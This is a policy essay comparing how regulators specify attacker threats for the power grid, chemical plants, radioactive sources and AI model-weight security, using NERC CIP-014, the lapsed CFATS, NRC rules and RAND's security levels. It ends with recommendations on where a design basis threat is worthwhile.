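Nuclear operators have to pay for defences because the NRC tells them which attackers to defeat. Governments give most other critical facilities no such instruction. In the United States, electricity companies decide for themselves who might attack their substations, and hospitals with dangerous radioactive material follow a fixed list of security measures. Chemical plants have had no federal anti-terrorism standards since July 2023. AI companies choose their own level of security, although the research organisation RAND has published a scale that defines each level by the attacker it should stop.

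### The power grid

In April 2013, attackers with rifles shot and damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, avoided a large blackout by rerouting power, but the damage cost more than $15 million. The police have never publicly identified the attackers.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, ordered a physical security standard in March 2014. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's binding standards, responded with CIP-014. According to FERC's order approving it, the standard is meant to protect the most critical facilities. It took effect in 2015 (Hughes, 2023, *Substation Physical Security*). It applies to substations whose loss could destabilise a region's grid, split it apart or cause cascading failures, and to the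 control centres that run them.

The owner of such a substation has to assess the threat to it. NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), a draft of the latest version, lists three things to consider: the site's characteristics; how frequent, near and severe past attacks on similar facilities were; and warnings from the police, government agencies or the industry's information-sharing centre. NRC staff use similar factors, but each substation owner applies them alone, so two companies with similar substations in the same state can prepare for different attackers. The information-sharing centre has produced a DBT for the industry, but the standard does not require anyone to use it.

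The owner then writes a security plan, and an outside expert reviews it. The owner can reject the expert's recommendations if it records its reasons. Auditors check that the documents exist and that the owner has carried out the plan, but nobody stages a mock attack. Mejia's *Physical Security* lists threat evaluations and security plans among the auditors' priorities for 2026.

In December 2022, gunfire disabled two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. Five undamaged substations also had to shut down, and about 42,000 customers lost power during a cold spell. Twelve days later, FERC told NERC to study whether the standard should cover more substations, whether owners were assessing risk properly, and whether every transmission substation should have a minimum level of protection.

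Robb (2023), NERC's chief executive, recommended against extending the standard or setting a minimum. He reasoned that losing a substation the standard doesn't cover would cause only a local outage, that risks differ between regions, and that some utilities can restore service quickly with spare or mobile equipment. He also pointed out that cameras alone could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that utilities had reported spending $10 million to $15 million on substation security. If $10 million is the cost of protecting one site, protecting all of the roughly 55,000 American transmission substations would cost $550 billion. Industry panelists at a later conference also opposed a mandatory minimum, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014*.

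NERC therefore rewrote only the part of the standard that tells owners how to identify their critical substations. FERC (2026) approved the new version, CIP-014-4, on 10 September. Ontario's grid operator, IESO, describes the requirements on threats, security plans and outside review as substantively unchanged in its *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026). The new version takes effect on 1 October 2028, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), almost six years after the Moore County attack. Substations outside the standard will still have no minimum protection.

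Grid owners have far more evidence about attackers than the NRC has. Robb counted almost 1,700 physical security incidents in 2022, up 10.5% on the year before, though most were vandalism, tampering, arson or gunfire that did not affect the supply. This record is a good guide to rifle attacks but contains very little about drones, so an owner who relies on it has the same problem as the NRC with a capability that has recently become cheap.

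### Chemical plants

The Department of Homeland Security began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007, and GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) describes how they worked. By 2023, the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had designated as high-risk about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 American sites with hazardous chemicals, mainly because of the amounts and concentrations they held. These sites had to meet 18 performance standards on matters such as fences, access, staff checks and computer security. Each site wrote a security plan, and CISA was supposed to inspect the site every two years.

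The standards did not specify an attacker that sites had to be able to defeat, but inspections still found serious problems. Some plants had incomplete or unmonitored intrusion alarms, and others had failed to run some background checks.

Congress had only authorised the programme for limited periods. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick Senate vote, and the authority expired on 28 July. CISA's *Unofficial Redline of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Technical Amendments Final* carries a notice that the agency can no longer inspect sites or make them follow their security plans. Owners now decide what security they need.

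Of the losses, owners and officials mention terrorist vetting most often. CISA had been checking about 500,000 people with access to high-risk plants against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private companies cannot see. It found 13 matches. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year, or a dollar per person, and addressed the threat from insiders, whom fences do little to stop. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer vetting voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, citing the legal and practical difficulties of vetting people without a regulatory programme.

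Voluntary help has shrunk too. CISA's ChemLock programme offers free advice and assessments, but the agency has stopped most of its site visits. Active staff in its two main divisions for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025. In February 2025, CISA drafted the first new assessment of risks to the sector since 2015, but has put it on hold.

Attempts to revive the standards have failed so far, although the chemical industry supports them. 3E, a provider of chemical safety information, reported that Representative Laurel Lee had proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee would have set aside $70 million to run the programme. In September 2026, GAO still described the programme as discontinued.

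### Hospitals and other users of radioactive sources

Hospitals use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer and irradiate blood, and industrial firms use them to inspect welds. Someone who stole one could expose people to radiation or scatter the material with explosives. A federal rule, 10 CFR part 37, protects about 80,000 of the most dangerous quantities of radioactive material, which fall into two categories. Without shielding, category 1 material can kill a person nearby within minutes to an hour, and category 2 material can do so within hours to days.

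The rule requires fixed security measures without specifying an attacker. Users must control access, detect intruders and arrange for the local police to respond, but they don't have to show that they could defeat a given number of attackers. The IAEA's representative threat statements for lesser risks work similarly.

In April, the NRC (2026) proposed relaxing several of these measures under the same presidential order that led to its new security rule for reactors. Comments closed on 11 May, and the NRC does not appear to have issued a final version.

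| Measure | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat background checks on people with unescorted access | Every 10 years | None |
| Refresher training | Every year | Every 3 years |
| Coordination with local police | Every year | Every 3 years |
| Confirming that category 2 material is still there | Every week | No fixed interval |
| Testing and maintaining alarms | Separate programme | No separate programme |
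| Backup communications | Required | No specific requirement |

Training and police coordination would still have to happen sooner after certain changes at a site.

The NRC's reasons vary in strength. It is probably right that a firm that uses a weld-inspection device every day will soon notice if it goes missing, but this doesn't help with a device in storage. The NRC justifies ending repeat background checks by saying that none since 2013 has caused anyone to lose access. But it does not say how many people were checked, and dangerous insiders are rare. CISA's vetting found about one match per 38,000 people. At that rate, checking 50,000 people would find nobody about a quarter of the time. This is only a rough guide because CISA's vetting and the repeat background checks look for different things.

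The case for dropping alarm tests is the weakest. The NRC expects users to notice and fix faults because the alarms must work, but some alarms fail silently. If a sensor fails once every ten years on average and the user tests it annually, it will be broken about 5% of the time. Without tests, the fault could go unnoticed until a theft.

The NRC wrote that it was "mindful of the current threat environment" but did not describe that environment. Because the rule does not define an attacker, the public cannot tell whether the NRC thinks thieves have become less capable or thinks its earlier requirements were too strict.

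### AI laboratories and data centres

AI companies have to protect their models' weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company can't get every copy back. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attack each should be able to stop.

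| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

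RAND's scale is close to a set of DBTs that include the attacker's budget. Because the levels depend on what attackers spend, they adjust to falling prices, unlike the NRC's list of weapons and numbers. GPT-6.2 Astra needed $168 on the UK's hardened test network. At that price, an amateur's $1,000 would pay for five runs, though a real target with live defenders would be harder. Even so, a company that met SL1 or SL2 when RAND published the scale may no longer meet it under the same definitions. The company would find out only if somebody tested its defences again with current tools.

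No government appears to require RAND's levels. The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cyber security for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose which attackers to defend against. A US defence act passed in December 2025 required the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys, which would affect only its suppliers.

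RAND's scale covers theft, not attacks meant to destroy a data centre. No federal physical security standard appears to cover such attacks on American commercial data centres either.

### Three tests

The table compares these arrangements with the American nuclear DBT.

| Facilities | Does anyone name the attacker? | Does anyone test the defence? | Can the standard change quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
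| Nuclear plants | Yes, the NRC, with the details secret | Yes, with mock attacks | Yes on paper, but the NRC took 19 months after September 2001 |
| Critical substations | Each owner, for its own sites | No, but an outside expert reviews the plan | Owners can update their own assessments, but NERC's latest revision will take almost six years |
| High-risk chemical plants, before July 2023 | No | Inspectors checked the security plan | Partly, since the performance standards were broad |
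| High-risk chemical plants, now | Only if the owner does | Only if the owner does | No standard |
| Radioactive sources | No | Inspectors check the measures | No, each change needs a new rule |
| AI companies | RAND does, and the EU code asks companies to | Mostly the company's choice | Yes, because each company can change its own |

Defining the attacker makes a realistic test possible. Without that definition, an inspector can confirm that a hospital has an alarm and a locked door, but can't say whether the door is strong enough. The test can give false confidence if the description of the attacker is out of date. A fixed list of required security measures has the same problem, and it is harder to notice because the list doesn't include the assumptions behind it.

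An AI company that can raise its security target in a week can lower it just as fast if the target delays a product.

### Would attackers switch to softer targets?

The main argument for giving more facilities a DBT is that attackers who find nuclear plants too difficult may choose easier targets. Some evidence supports this. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Assassinations of officials elsewhere also increased after embassies were strengthened. Ordinary criminals seem to switch less readily. In a 2009 review of 102 crime prevention projects, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers found displacement in about a quarter of the observations and a drop in nearby crime in about as many.

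Cheaper tools could push attackers toward facilities that have a design basis threat or toward those that don't. In a hypothetical example, a group chooses the target with the highest expected harm, which is the harm from a successful attack multiplied by the chance of success. A successful attack would do 100 units of harm at a nuclear plant and 5 at a substation.

| Situation | Nuclear plant | Substation | Group's choice |
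|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tool | 2% × 100 = 2 | 80% × 5 = 4 | Substation |
| With the new tool | 6% × 100 = 6 | 90% × 5 = 4.5 | Nuclear plant |
| With the new tool, after the plant's defences improve | 2% × 100 = 2 | 90% × 5 = 4.5 | Substation |

The tool at first makes the plant, the harder target, more attractive, because an attack on the substation was already likely to succeed and the tool could improve its odds only slightly. When the regulator revises the DBT and the plant upgrades its defenses to match, the group goes back to the substation. The revision is still worthwhile, but it reduces expected harm only from 6 to 4.5. An analyst who looked only at the plant would have reported a fall from 6 to 2.

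The example leaves out people who previously couldn't attack anything. Soft targets take little skill to attack, so a small improvement in an amateur's abilities brings many of them within reach. The few public cases fit this pattern. The man arrested in Nashville allegedly chose a substation, and the Las Vegas truck bomber chose a hotel. Newcomers like these are a better reason to protect soft targets than the possibility that groups will give up on reactors.

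### Where a DBT would be worth having

A full DBT would be far too expensive for most facilities. At the earlier rough figure of $16 million a year for a nuclear guard force, guarding 3,200 chemical plants to the same standard would cost about $51 billion a year. Testing each plant every three years would take more than four exercises every working day.

Secrecy is also harder at that scale. The NRC shares its restricted documents with the operators of about 55 power plant sites, but thousands of chemical firms and hospitals could not keep a common document secret for long. An attacker who read it would know exactly what level of attack the facilities were prepared to stop.

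Where damage can be repaired, spare equipment is often a better use of money. Power returned to Moore County within about four days. Spares that cut a four-day outage to one day would save as many customer-hours as defences that stopped three attacks in four. They would work whether the attacker used a rifle, a drone or a computer, and they also help after storms. However, a new large transformer can take two years or more to arrive, so a utility needs to decide in advance how many to keep. That number depends on how many substations one group could damage at once, so the utility still has to make an assumption about the attacker.

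Spare equipment does not help after a toxic gas release or the theft of a radioactive source or an AI model. The case for a DBT is strongest for facilities facing these risks, especially where there are few such sites. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so a government could set a DBT for them, share the details with cleared staff and test the defences regularly. For chemical plants, Congress would first have to restore the lapsed security programme. CISA could then set a DBT for the small share of high-risk plants where a release could kill large numbers of people nearby.

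For radioactive sources, the NRC could keep a fixed list but base it on a written threat statement, and update both when thieves' tools improve. Grid owners need less than a full DBT. NERC could require every owner of a critical substation to start from the same description of an attacker, including the use of drones, and then adjust it for local conditions, so that owners would no longer each have to guess at the threat.
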